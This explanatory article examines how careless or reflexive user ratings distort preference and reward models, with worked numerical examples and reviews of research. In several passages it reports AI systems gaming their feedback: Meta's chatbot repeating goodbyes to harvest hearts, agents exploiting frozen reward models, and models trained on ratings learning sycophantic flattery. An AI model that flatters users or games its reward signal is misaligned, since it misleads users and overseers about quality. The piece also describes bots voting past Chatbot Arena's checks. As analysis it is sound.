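# How careless thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings distort what an AI system learns about preferences

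## How ratings become a learned preference, and what makes a rating careless

Many AI products let users rate answers with small thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or sometimes by choosing between two answers side by side. Developers collect these ratings and use them to fit a preference model, a learned component that predicts what a user, or a whole population of users, will approve of. If they then use its score to train another model, typically the chatbot that writes the answers, the preference model is called a reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A careless rating is one that a user gives without judging the content, for example out of boredom or habit, or to make the button go away. Developers treat these clicks as judgments too, and usually nobody at the company checks them.

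Suppose an assistant tracks whether a user likes short answers. Over a few weeks, the user carefully rates 20 short answers, 14 up and 6 down. The 6 thumbs-down are accurate, since some questions need a long answer. Then, while waiting for a train, the user gives 15 more short answers a thumbs-down within two minutes without reading them. The log now holds 14 thumbs-up and 21 thumbs-down. The user's taste hasn't changed, but an assistant that counts every rating equally now has more evidence against short answers than for them, so it starts writing long ones.

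### From the click to the rule

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned users' reactions into changes in the behaviour of its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold on a response to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The team took one million examples from live traffic and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Each example includes up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a 1 or a 0 for heart or no heart, but no record of whether the user read the response.

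The team fitted a classifier to these rows to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart. They then trained the chat model to produce responses that the classifier scores highly, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts collected 28% more of them than the baseline. The share of responses containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one conversation the model repeated its farewell turn after turn while the user typed gibberish. Users tend to leave a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one.

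No user had asked for that. It is a learned rule, a pattern the system applies beyond the items people rated. Likewise, in the short-answers case, the 15 thumbs-down ratings concern 15 particular answers, but they change how the assistant treats every short answer it might write, on any subject.

### Turning ratings into scores

For a choice between two answers, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from strengths. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ replaces the strengths with scores that can take any value, and the probability then depends only on the difference between two scores:

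$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The model then predicts that a user picks A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to make the logged choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of a penalty, $-\log P$, over those choices. The penalty is 0.31 if the user picks A and 1.31 if the user picks B. The pull on the score difference is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a choice that contradicts the current scores moves them almost three times as far as one that agrees. This is sensible when the surprising choice reflects a judgment, but a careless click against a well-established preference gets the same extra pull.

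A single thumb has no second answer to compare with, so the model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up from one score:

$$P(\text{up}) = \sigma(s), \qquad s = b + w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

Here the $\phi$ are features of the answer, the $w$ are weights and $b$ is a constant. (In a large model such as Meta's classifier, a neural network computes the score, but the last step is the same.) Suppose the only feature is whether an answer is formal, with a weight of 0.5 and $b = 0$. The model predicts a thumbs-up for a formal answer with probability $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. If a user gives one formal answer a thumbs-down, a single training step of size 0.5 lowers the weight by $0.5 \times 0.62 = 0.31$, to 0.19. The predicted approval of every formal answer then drops to about 0.55, including answers no one has seen.

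Developers knew early on that people misclick. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. They assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, because people keep making errors even when one option is far better. Under this assumption no choice, however odd, gets a probability below 5%, which limits the damage any one click can do. But the 10% rate is the same for every rater at every moment, so it is a poor fit for errors concentrated in a burst, meaning many ratings by one user within a few minutes.

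### Where a system keeps the rule, and who suffers from an error

Meta's goodbyes were stored in weights that all users share, so an error there affects everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that pooling everyone's ratings amounts to assuming a single user with the average preference. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that always gives the majority's choice leaves 49% unhappy every time. Averaging gives some protection against one careless person, since 15 clicks have little effect among a million ratings. Careless ratings shift a shared model only when many users give them or when there are few other ratings on the same question. The shift then also affects people who have never rated an answer.

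A system can instead keep a small numerical profile for each user. *LoRe* (2025) learns a set of basic reward functions from many users' ratings and gives each user a short list of weights over them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on the same design, with a Bradley-Terry model that turns each user's weighted score difference into a probability. In the notation of *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), the reward for user $u$ is

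$$r_u(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_u^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}(x,y)$$

where each entry of $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ scores response $y$ to prompt $x$ on one style, such as conciseness or formality. Say a user's weights are 0.7 for conciseness and 0.3 for formality. A short casual answer with style scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.69, and a long formal one with 0.2 and 0.9 gets 0.41. Swap the two weights and the ranking reverses.

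An error in such a profile mainly affects one user, but far fewer careless ratings can cause it. For a new user, *LoRe* keeps the shared basis fixed and learns only the weights, from a handful of examples. Needing so few examples is the method's appeal, but it also means that a burst of careless ratings can make up a large share of the data about that user (15 of 35 ratings in the short-answers case). *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* criticizes earlier methods of this type for storing the weights as a single point with no record of how uncertain they are. Two users can then have identical profiles even if one rated carefully and the other spent two minutes tapping. Errors can also affect other users, because anyone whose ratings help train the shared basis has some influence on everybody else's rewards.

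The rule can also be written as a sentence. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that store short notes in plain language, kept strictly separate for each user. A language model first discards feedback that contains no information, such as "Thank you", then condenses the rest into a note. If a similar note exists, the system merges the two and replaces the old one; otherwise it adds the new note. Before acting, the agent looks up the notes that seem relevant to the task. An error in a note again affects only one user, but it can affect any task for which the agent retrieves that note.

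Liang and colleagues' simulated users explain themselves in words ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"). A thumbs-down explains nothing, so a system that wrote notes from clicks would have to guess the reason, and a note like "prefers long answers" need not carry any count of the ratings behind it. A wrong note can be worse than none. After the researchers changed the simulated users' tastes, an agent that could ask questions beforehand but could not take corrections afterwards succeeded at 35.7% of household tasks, against 44.8% for an agent with no memory at all. Once it had a confident note it stopped asking. (In a shopping task the same design stayed well ahead of the agent with no memory, 56.0% to 27.0%, so this is not a general law. The notes were also out of date and did not come from careless ratings.)

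### Batch training and online updating

In batch training, developers collect ratings for a while and then fit the model to all of them at once. Meta trained its chat model this way, and one round of reinforcement learning took one to two days on 256 processors. In online updating, the model changes while the ratings come in. Liang and colleagues' agents revise their notes right after a correction. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the agent acted while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far.

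*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents learn to exploit a frozen reward model, and without new feedback nobody can close the loopholes they find. This is a good argument for the online approach, but that approach also lets bad ratings take effect at once. With batch training, the 15 thumbs-down would do nothing until the next run, and someone might notice before then that they all arrived within two minutes. An assistant that updated after every click could be writing long answers before the train came, though its user would see the change immediately and could push back.

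What an online system learns also depends on how it treats old ratings. If it refits to all its stored ratings at each update, as Christiano and colleagues did, the 20 careful ratings still count. If it takes one training step per click and then discards the click, the latest ratings tend to have more influence than earlier ones.

### Four kinds of misleading rating

Fifteen thumbs-down on short answers could come about in several ways, and the log might look the same in all of them.

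The user may not have read the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, call such votes apathetic. They studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Visitors come because the models are free to use, and some have no reason to care which button they press. Zhao and colleagues treat these visitors as clicking at random. The user at the station instead did one-sided clicking, giving the same rating every time. The difference may not matter much with paired choices, because if a site shuffles the order of the answers, someone who always picks the left one is choosing at random between the answers themselves. Single thumbs ratings have no order to shuffle, so 15 identical clicks all push the model in the same direction.

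A rating can be fast without being careless if the rater had time to take in the content. Christiano and colleagues' paid raters took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, which is faster than the user at the station, but they were watching clips of one or two seconds.

A rating is arbitrary when the rater paid attention but the question is one on which careful people disagree or are indifferent. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to questions like "How can the education system be improved?", and the students agreed with each other very little. In the short-answers case, the user might have read all 15 answers and been torn each time between brevity and detail. Zhao and colleagues argue that votes like these are useful information rather than noise, because they show that two models are about equally good. A single arbitrary vote often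 looks exactly like an apathetic one, and a filter that removes everyone who disagrees with the majority will remove honest people too.

An adversarial rating is one meant to mislead the system. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to climb the Chatbot Arena ranking. The developer's program submits a prompt, works out whether either answer came from the favoured model, votes for it if so, and repeats. The researchers' detector recognised the answers of three test models at least 91% of the time. In October 2024 they also used a program to send 100 queries to the live site and got past its bot checks. They voted "tie" every time to avoid contaminating the data. An adversary will adapt to a filter, which a bored user has no reason to do.

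The remaining kind is harder to think of as an error, because the user reads the answer, likes it and honestly says so. But the rating rewards the wrong thing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model that either took their side or did not. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and came away less willing to repair the conflict. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found less willingness to make amends. Because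 these ratings aren't careless, even a perfect detector of inattention would let them through, and a model trained on them would learn to flatter.

### Why product ratings lack the usual controls

Researchers have some control over how carefully paid raters work. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a short written description of each task and let them mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, so that raters with no opinion could say so. Employers can also include test questions with known answers, or show the same item twice to see whether the rating changes.

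*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) explains why these last two checks do not work in a product. The users choose the questions, so the company has no stock of known answers to test them with, and it cannot require anyone to judge the same pair again. Having experts check the ratings would mean reviewing every prompt and response separately. Users also have no pay at stake and no duty to be consistent. Cai and Li still want to use their ratings, because the person who asked the question is often the best judge of the answer, while a hired annotator may know nothing about the subject. They propose estimating each user's attentiveness, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the ratings follow real judgment rather than chance.

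Existing controls mostly address problems other than careless rating. Chatbot Arena limits the number of votes per internet address, runs bot detection and compares each user's votes with historical patterns, but Zhao and colleagues judge that its filters are better at catching bots than at separating careless voters from careful ones. At Meta, expert annotators supplied the comparisons for the helpfulness and safety models. For the hearts, Han and colleagues tried a light filter against examples that penalised proper refusals, saw only marginal improvement, and trained on the data, including adversarial examples, without major filtering.

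## What theory predicts when a burst of careless ratings is learned from

How much harm careless ratings do depends mostly on whether the clicks are random or all go the same way. Cai and Li have a simple equation for random clicking. A user chooses between two answers, A and B, and $p$ is the share of people who would prefer A if they judged carefully. A user with attentiveness $\eta$ then picks A with probability

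$$P(\text{choose A}) = \tfrac12 + \eta\,\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

At $\eta = 1$ this equals $p$, and at $\eta = 0$ it equals one half regardless of the answers. In between, the user in effect judges the answers with probability $\eta$ and tosses a fair coin otherwise.

### Random clicking weakens a preference

Suppose 80% of people prefer A, but 30% of the choices are coin tosses, so attentiveness is $\eta = 0.7$. A will then win $0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.71$ of the logged comparisons, and its margin over a coin toss shrinks from 30 points to 21. Chance error falls only with the square root of the number of ratings, so detecting the smaller margin takes about $1/0.7^2 \approx 2$ times as many ratings. If 100 careful ratings were enough to detect the preference, the developer now needs about 200. With $\eta = 0.2$, the developer would need 2,500.

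Even with millions of ratings, the scores still come out wrong. In the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of 1.39 and a 71% preference to 0.90. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of 0.90 more precise but doesn't move it closer to 1.39. This matters when developers add several scores together, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety, because the weakened preference then counts for less than it should. A developer who knew that $\eta$ was 0.7 could recover the 80% preference by dividing the margin above 50% by 0.7, which gives $0.5 + 0.21/0.7 = 0.8$, but $\eta$ is difficult to know.

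Random clicking never reverses the direction of a single comparison, but with separate thumbs ratings it can reverse the order of two types of answer if users pay much less attention to one of them. Cai and Li suggest that users may read long, detailed answers less carefully. Suppose careful readers would approve 90% of long answers and 70% of short ones, but 60% of the thumbs on long answers are random, with up and down equally likely. Long answers then get an approval rate of $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.66$, below the 0.70 for short answers.

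### One-sided clicking can reverse an order

If some users press thumbs-up by reflex, much less is needed. Call the true approval rate $q$ and the share of reflex clicks $c$. The log then shows an approval of $(1-c)\,q + c$. Suppose careful users approve 60% of type A answers and 70% of type B answers, but 40% of the ratings on type A are reflex thumbs-up, against 5% on type B:

$$\text{A: } 0.60 \times 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.76 \qquad \text{B: } 0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.715$$

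The preference model learns to score A above B. More ratings increase its confidence in this ranking, because a larger sample doesn't change the 40% and 5% shares of reflex clicks. The order reverses once reflex clicks make up more than about 29% of the ratings on type A. If both types had the same share of reflex clicks, B would stay ahead (at 40% for both, A shows 0.76 and B shows 0.82). The reversal therefore depends on reflex clicks gathering on one type of answer. This could plausibly happen, since Meta's users tended to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and reflex clicks could gather in such places too.

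Paired choices offer some protection because swapping the positions of two answers doesn't change the comparison. Suppose a rater errs at rate $\varepsilon_p$ when the first answer is better and at rate $\varepsilon_n$ when the second is, and the first answer is better in a share $\pi$ of the pairs. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for training purposes, this is equivalent to errors at one common rate, $\pi\varepsilon_p + (1-\pi)\varepsilon_n$, in both directions. In the paper's example, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs and the error rates are 0 and 0.5, which gives a common rate of 0.1. The paper uses this result to justify a loss function that tolerates such errors.

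A rater who always presses the left button on a site that shuffles its answers has a common rate of one half, the same as a rater who tosses a coin.

Swapping positions doesn't help against a habit that follows the content. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pick it on either side. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers over those of an older model, regardless of quality. Here the errors all fall on pairs in which the older model did better, and a reward model trained on these choices would simply learn that GPT-4's style wins. (Their noise model requires both error rates to be below one half, which rules out a rater this extreme.)

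Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point more generally, about paid raters whose judgment shifts under stress. If the shifts are independent and centred on the rater's stable preference, they behave like extra noise, and averaging over many ratings removes most of it. If some states are common for long periods and push judgments in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the effect, even if the raters never influence each other. Checking whether raters agree doesn't reveal the bias, because people who share it agree with each other. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data on whether stress has this effect. The argument about averaging doesn't depend on stress, so it also applies to reflex clicks.

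Huber's contamination model describes a worst case, in which a fixed share of the data comes from a completely arbitrary source. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, explains that no amount of data then guarantees that an estimate settles on the true value. If 15 of every 35 ratings can be anything at all, and 70% of the other 20 are thumbs-up, the measured approval can be anywhere from 40% (14 of 35) to 83% (29 of 35), however many ratings are collected. The review calls this model pessimistic because reasonable conditions on the bad data often allow better estimates. Knowing that the careless clicks were coin tosses would be one such condition.

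Some evidence suggests that the coin-toss assumption is too optimistic about human raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those raters may have been answering honestly but found the questions hard, so the figure isn't a direct measure of carelessness.

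### The short-answers case in numbers

The calculations below work through the example of the user at the station, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements from a real assistant. Suppose the assistant keeps an estimate of how likely this user is to approve a short answer, and prefers short answers when the estimate is above 0.5.

First take an assistant that counts all ratings equally. It starts with what statisticians call a uniform Beta prior, meaning that before any ratings it treats every approval rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $u$ thumbs-up and $d$ thumbs-down, its estimate is

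$$\frac{u+1}{u+d+2}$$

The 20 careful ratings, 14 up and 6 down, give an estimate of $15/22 = 0.68$. The 15 careless thumbs-down lower it to $15/37 = 0.41$. The estimate reaches 0.50 after the eighth careless rating and drops below it after the ninth.

The assistant also becomes confident in its mistake. The same calculation puts the probability that the user approves more than half of all short answers at 96% before the burst and 12% after it. The formula treats the ratings as 35 separate judgments, although 15 of them have a single cause, the user's two minutes of boredom. If the assistant had counted the whole burst as one thumbs-down, its estimate would have been $15/23 = 0.65$. If the user had clicked at random, with seven or eight thumbs-up among the 15, the estimate would have ended near 0.61, and the assistant would have kept writing short answers.

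An assistant that updates online might instead use a simple running estimate $v$. After each rating $x$, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, it moves a tenth of the way towards the rating:

$$v \leftarrow v + 0.1\,(x - v)$$

Every thumbs-down therefore multiplies $v$ by 0.9. Starting from 0.7, the estimate falls to 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and then 0.46, so the fourth careless click takes it below 0.5. After all fifteen, it is $0.7 \times 0.9^{15} = 0.14$.

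The estimate recovers faster in the online design than in the equal-count design. Suppose that after the burst the user goes back to rating carefully and approves 70% of short answers. In the online design, the estimate after $n$ careful ratings is on average $0.7 - 0.556 \times 0.9^n$, which passes 0.5 at the tenth rating. In the equal-count design, it is on average $(15 + 0.7n)/(37 + n)$, which takes 18 ratings to pass 0.5 and then rises very slowly toward 0.7.

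| | All ratings count equally | Online, step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the burst | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| After 4 careless thumbs-down | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| After 15 careless thumbs-down | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Careful ratings needed to pass 0.5 again | 18 | 10 |
| Careful ratings needed to reach 0.65 | about 180 | 23 |

So the online assistant makes the bigger error but recovers from it sooner. Its estimate also depends on when the burst comes. If the 15 careless clicks had come before the 20 careful ones, the online estimate would have ended at about 0.63 on average rather than 0.14. The equal-count assistant ends at 0.41 in either order. A different step size would change all the online figures. With a smaller step, each careless click does less damage, but each careful click also repairs less.

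### Why the error can outlast the burst

Users rate few of the answers they get, so it takes many answers to collect ten careful ratings. If this user rates 4% of short answers, ten ratings take about 250 short answers. At 0.1%, the rate at which Meta's users left hearts, they would take 10,000. The 4% is only an assumption, and the real rate would have to be measured.

The 250 also have to be short answers. The burst changed the assistant's estimate, so it now writes few of those, which cuts off most of the ratings that could correct the estimate. Suppose four in five of its answers were short before the burst and one in ten are now. The user would have seen 250 short answers in about 310 answers before the burst, but it now takes 2,500, or about four months at 20 answers a day.

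Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses this pattern, known as the hot stove effect. A learner who thinks badly of an option tries it less, so a mistaken bad opinion tends to last, while further tries tend to correct a mistaken good one. In Denrell's example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average of those results was good, but only once more if it was bad. If the first two tries average +1, the expected final average is $2/12$, or about 0.17. If they average −1, it is $-2/3$, because one more try dilutes the early results much less than ten do. Over many learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero, even though every learner averages the results correctly.

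Denrell proves that the bias also appears under the update rule used by the online assistant above, which gives more weight to recent results. Bayesian learners, who take the number of tries into account, are right on average, but in the standard case with normal distributions most of them still underestimate the option. The bias fades as the number of tries grows, though this could take a while for the user with the assistant.

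Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a similar result for choices among several options. They assume that a better record never makes an option less likely to be tried again, and that when the learner passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the observed average of every option is, in expectation, at or below its true value. Their formula for a very small case can be applied to the assistant. Suppose the user approves 70% of short answers and 60% of long ones, and the assistant writes one of each, then a third in whichever style did better (short if they tie). The average rating is then, in expectation, 6.3 percentage points too low for short answers and 3.6 points too low for long ones.

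In both papers, bad luck alone produces the bias, even though every observation is honest. A burst of careless ratings is much worse because it can put the estimate at 0.41 or 0.14 in two minutes. An assistant that always picks the style with the higher estimate will then keep giving long answers as long as their estimate stays near 0.60. The user approves of 60% of those answers instead of 70%, a drop that may be too small to complain about.

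A burst of 15 thumbs-up would raise the equal-count estimate to $30/37 = 0.81$, but the assistant would then write more short answers, and the ratings on those would bring the estimate back down. Theory therefore predicts that errors from careless thumbs-down last longer than errors from careless thumbs-up, at least in a system that acts on what it learns.

The effect also depends on how the system chooses between options. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a learner that always picked the option that currently looked best could get stuck on a worse one, and it never stopped underestimating the best option. A learner that gave extra chances to options it had rarely tried soon estimated the best one accurately. An assistant that still wrote a short answer now and then could recover in the same way, though the user would sometimes get answers in a style their ratings suggest they dislike.

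### Why summary figures miss the error

Developers usually judge a preference model by its accuracy, the share of ratings it predicts correctly in a held-out set that was not used for training. Suppose the held-out set has 500 ratings and 15 of them concern short answers. A wrong rule about short answers can affect only those 15 predictions, so even if it turned all of them from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by $15/500$, or 3 percentage points.

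The real drop would be smaller. If the user approves 70% of short answers, a model that always predicts a thumbs-up for them is right about 10 or 11 times out of 15, and a model that always predicts a thumbs-down is right 4 or 5 times. The difference is about six ratings out of 500, or 1.2 points. Chance alone moves an accuracy of 75%, measured on 500 ratings, by about 2 points either way, so nobody looking at the overall figure would notice the drop.

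The held-out ratings may also have the same fault as the training ratings. Developers often set aside a random part of the same log, so the held-out part contains its share of the burst. In the whole log, 21 of the 35 ratings on short answers are thumbs-down. The test therefore favours a model that has wrongly learned to expect a thumbs-down on short answers, which predicts about 60% of those held-out ratings correctly, over a model that has learned the user's taste, which predicts about 40%. Reporting accuracy separately for short answers would make this difference easier to see, but it would mislead the developer unless the held-out ratings were careful.

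Benchmarks that developers build independently of the log avoid the shared fault, but their average scores can hide uneven errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The paper describes this as competitive with training on clean labels, though the random labels hurt performance on the harder chat questions and the reasoning questions more than on the safety questions. This result is also limited to random labels. A one-sided error about the length of answers for one user would barely change the score on a benchmark like this, and the benchmark would be the wrong test for an error in a single user's profile.

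### What ratings alone cannot reveal

One might hope to work out from the ratings themselves how careful the users were. Cai and Li show that this is impossible without further information, even in their simple model. They have two language models of different strength answer each prompt, and write $\mu$ for the win rate, the probability that careful people prefer model A's answer, averaged over prompts. If a user's prompts are typical of everyone's, the user picks model A with probability $\tfrac12 + \eta(\mu - \tfrac12)$. Now suppose users pick A 60% of the time. Model A may have a win rate of 0.6 among fully attentive users:

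$$0.5 + 1 \times (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.6$$

Or A may be better every single time, and the users may have an attentiveness of only 0.2:

$$0.5 + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.6$$

Both cases produce exactly the same pattern of ratings, so collecting more ratings won't help distinguish them. The combinations in between, such as a win rate of 0.7 with an attentiveness of 0.5, produce the same pattern too. Yet a developer should draw very different conclusions from the two cases. In the first, the models are close and the ratings are excellent, while in the second, one model is far better and most of the ratings are worthless.

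A developer can resolve this ambiguity with information from outside the ratings. Cai and Li suggest that the developer might know in advance that the win rate is at most 0.7. This rules out a win rate of 1 but still allows any attentiveness from 0.5 to 1. They also propose having engineers or language experts carefully judge a few tens of pairs to estimate the win rate $\mu$, and most of their analysis treats $\mu$ as known. However, an estimate from so few pairs is imprecise. With 40 pairs and a true win rate of 0.6, its standard error is almost 0.08. The estimate could easily be 0.68, and the developer would then put the users' attentiveness at 0.56 when it was really 1.

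Ratings can at least show which users are more attentive, provided the model holds. If one user picks A 70% of the time and another 60%, the first is twice as attentive as the second, whatever $\mu$ is. This requires that A is better on average and that both users ask similar questions and have similar tastes. Someone who prefers the weaker model's style will look inattentive.

The equation also fits the user at the station badly. It assumes that each user's attentiveness is constant. Cai and Li acknowledge this and suggest letting attentiveness depend on the prompt and the responses, but in a burst it changes over time. This user was fully attentive for 20 ratings and not at all for 15. The equation also assumes that careless clicks are random. If we apply it to single thumbs, no attentiveness between 0 and 1 can turn an approval rate of 0.70 into 0.40, because the lowest rate it can produce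 is 0.50. Someone who relied on the equation would have to conclude that the user dislikes short answers.

### A guarantee for noisy choices, and the carelessness it leaves out

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) gives the most detailed theory of how models generalize from unreliable choices. Preference optimization trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred answer. The paper covers a family of such methods, including the widely used direct preference optimization (DPO). It analyzes the population risk, which is how often the trained model will rank a new pair of answers wrongly.

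The analysis covers two kinds of noise. In the mislabelling model, each choice flips independently with probability $\epsilon$. In the uncertainty model, raters are more likely to err when the two answers are close in quality. They choose the better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward and a larger $\omega$ moves this probability closer to $1/2$.

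Random clicking is a form of mislabelling. Half of random clicks match the answer the user would have chosen anyway, so 30% random clicks amount to 15% flipped labels. In general, if a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped, Cai and Li's attentiveness $\eta$ equals $1 - 2\epsilon$.

The theorem describes each prompt by the list of $d$ numbers with which the language model represents it internally. The authors assume that these lists have equal length, like points on a sphere, and form two clusters. In one cluster the first of two possible responses is always the right one, and in the other cluster it is always the second. A number $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are, and $N$ is the number of training examples. If the clusters lie far enough apart and training stops early, then with high probability

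$$\epsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right) \quad\text{implies}\quad \text{risk} \le c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. The left side is the amount of noise that training can tolerate, and it approaches one half as the number of examples grows. The right side does not depend on the noise at all. With $d = 512$ and $\gamma = 1$, the exponential is about $10^{-15}$, so the model makes practically no errors. With $\gamma = 1/8$ it is 0.47, and the guarantee is nearly useless.

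The number of examples needed does grow with noise, at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This factor is two when 15% of labels are flipped, the same as for the 30% random clicks above. It rises to 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. At exactly 50%, the labels carry no information, and the expected risk is one half.

Taken literally, the formal version of the theorem doesn't apply to any realistic set of ratings. One condition requires the two clusters to point in almost opposite directions, at least 157 degrees apart. Another allows such a wide angle only if $\log N$ is greater than 24, which means more than 26 billion examples. So the theorem is better used as a qualitative guide, and the paper's experiments are stronger evidence for its practical relevance.

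In those experiments, random errors did the most damage where the model separated right and wrong cases least. Im and Li trained models on two of Anthropic's datasets for testing model behaviour, one about willingness to make "acausal trades" and the other about a desire to remove safety precautions, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between right and wrong cases was 18.3 for the first dataset and 5.1 for the second. Accuracy on the first held up to higher noise rates, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost in a straight line. The distance also depends on the model. For the safety dataset, it was 7.2 in a version of Llama trained to follow instructions and 3.3 in a smaller Llama, which was the least robust to noise.

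The user at the station would have approved 70% of the answers that got the 15 careless thumbs-down, so about 10 or 11 of those ratings are wrong. They make up 30% of the 35 ratings on short answers. If 30% of the ratings had flipped at random in both directions, approval would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.58, and short answers would still have come out ahead. Approval dropped to 0.40 because all the errors went the same way. The theory doesn't cover one-sided clicking on single thumbs, since the mislabelling model covers only errors that are equally likely in both directions, and the theory deals only with paired choices, where swapping the positions offers some protection.

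Im and Li's theorem also doesn't cover errors concentrated on one type of answer. They remark that it still holds if each example has its own chance of being wrong, with the average chance in place of $\epsilon$. Here, 10 or 11 errors among 500 ratings give an average of only about 2%, but the argument requires errors unrelated to content, and these all concern short answers. Im and Li also consider the case where someone arranges up to $N^c$ errors in the worst possible way, with $c$ between 0 and 1. (Fifteen out of 500 corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.44.) They expect a higher risk in that setting but do not prove a bound for it.

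Finally, Im and Li analyse only training on a fixed set of choices. They leave open how their analysis extends to online learning, where the model's behaviour affects which ratings come next. The assistant that has stopped writing short answers is in that position, because it no longer collects the ratings that would show its mistake.

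## Measurements of how carefully and consistently people rate

The calculations so far used assumed rates of careless clicking. The real rate is hard to measure because careful people also change their ratings. Someone who gives the same answer a thumbs-up on Monday and a thumbs-down on Friday may have clicked carelessly on one of those days, or read it properly both times and changed their mind. Before attributing an inconsistency to carelessness, a developer needs to know how inconsistent people are when they pay attention.

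### Rating the same thing twice

Much of the early evidence comes from film recommendations. When people rate the same films again on a five-star scale, their two ratings typically differ by 0.56 to 0.82 stars (root-mean-square difference, which gives large changes extra weight). When people rate the same film trailers several times, their ratings also vary, though they scatter around a stable central value.

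This scatter limits how well any system can predict ratings. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a user study in a commercial film community, calls this limit the magic barrier, the lowest error that any algorithm can be expected to reach when users are inconsistent. Suppose each rating is a person's stable opinion plus an independent error of typical size $s$. The difference between one person's two ratings of the same film contains two such errors, so its typical size is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and the film figures put $s$ at roughly 0.39 to 0.58 stars. Even an exact measure of everyone's stable opinion would therefore miss their next rating by about half a star.

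*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) studied how similar language models' answers are. Annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers in form, in meaning and overall, on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the two answers in reverse order. The average change was between 0.21 and 0.33 points, depending on the aspect. If annotators could choose only whole points, every changed rating moved by at least one point, so at most 21% to 33% of the ratings changed.

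Different annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put all items in the same order, was 0.69 for form, 0.47 overall and 0.45 for meaning. So people can be fairly consistent with themselves on questions where they disagree with others. This is one reason why low agreement, such as Zhao and colleagues found among careful students, is poor evidence of carelessness. But these annotators were judging similarity, and people may be less consistent about which answers they like.

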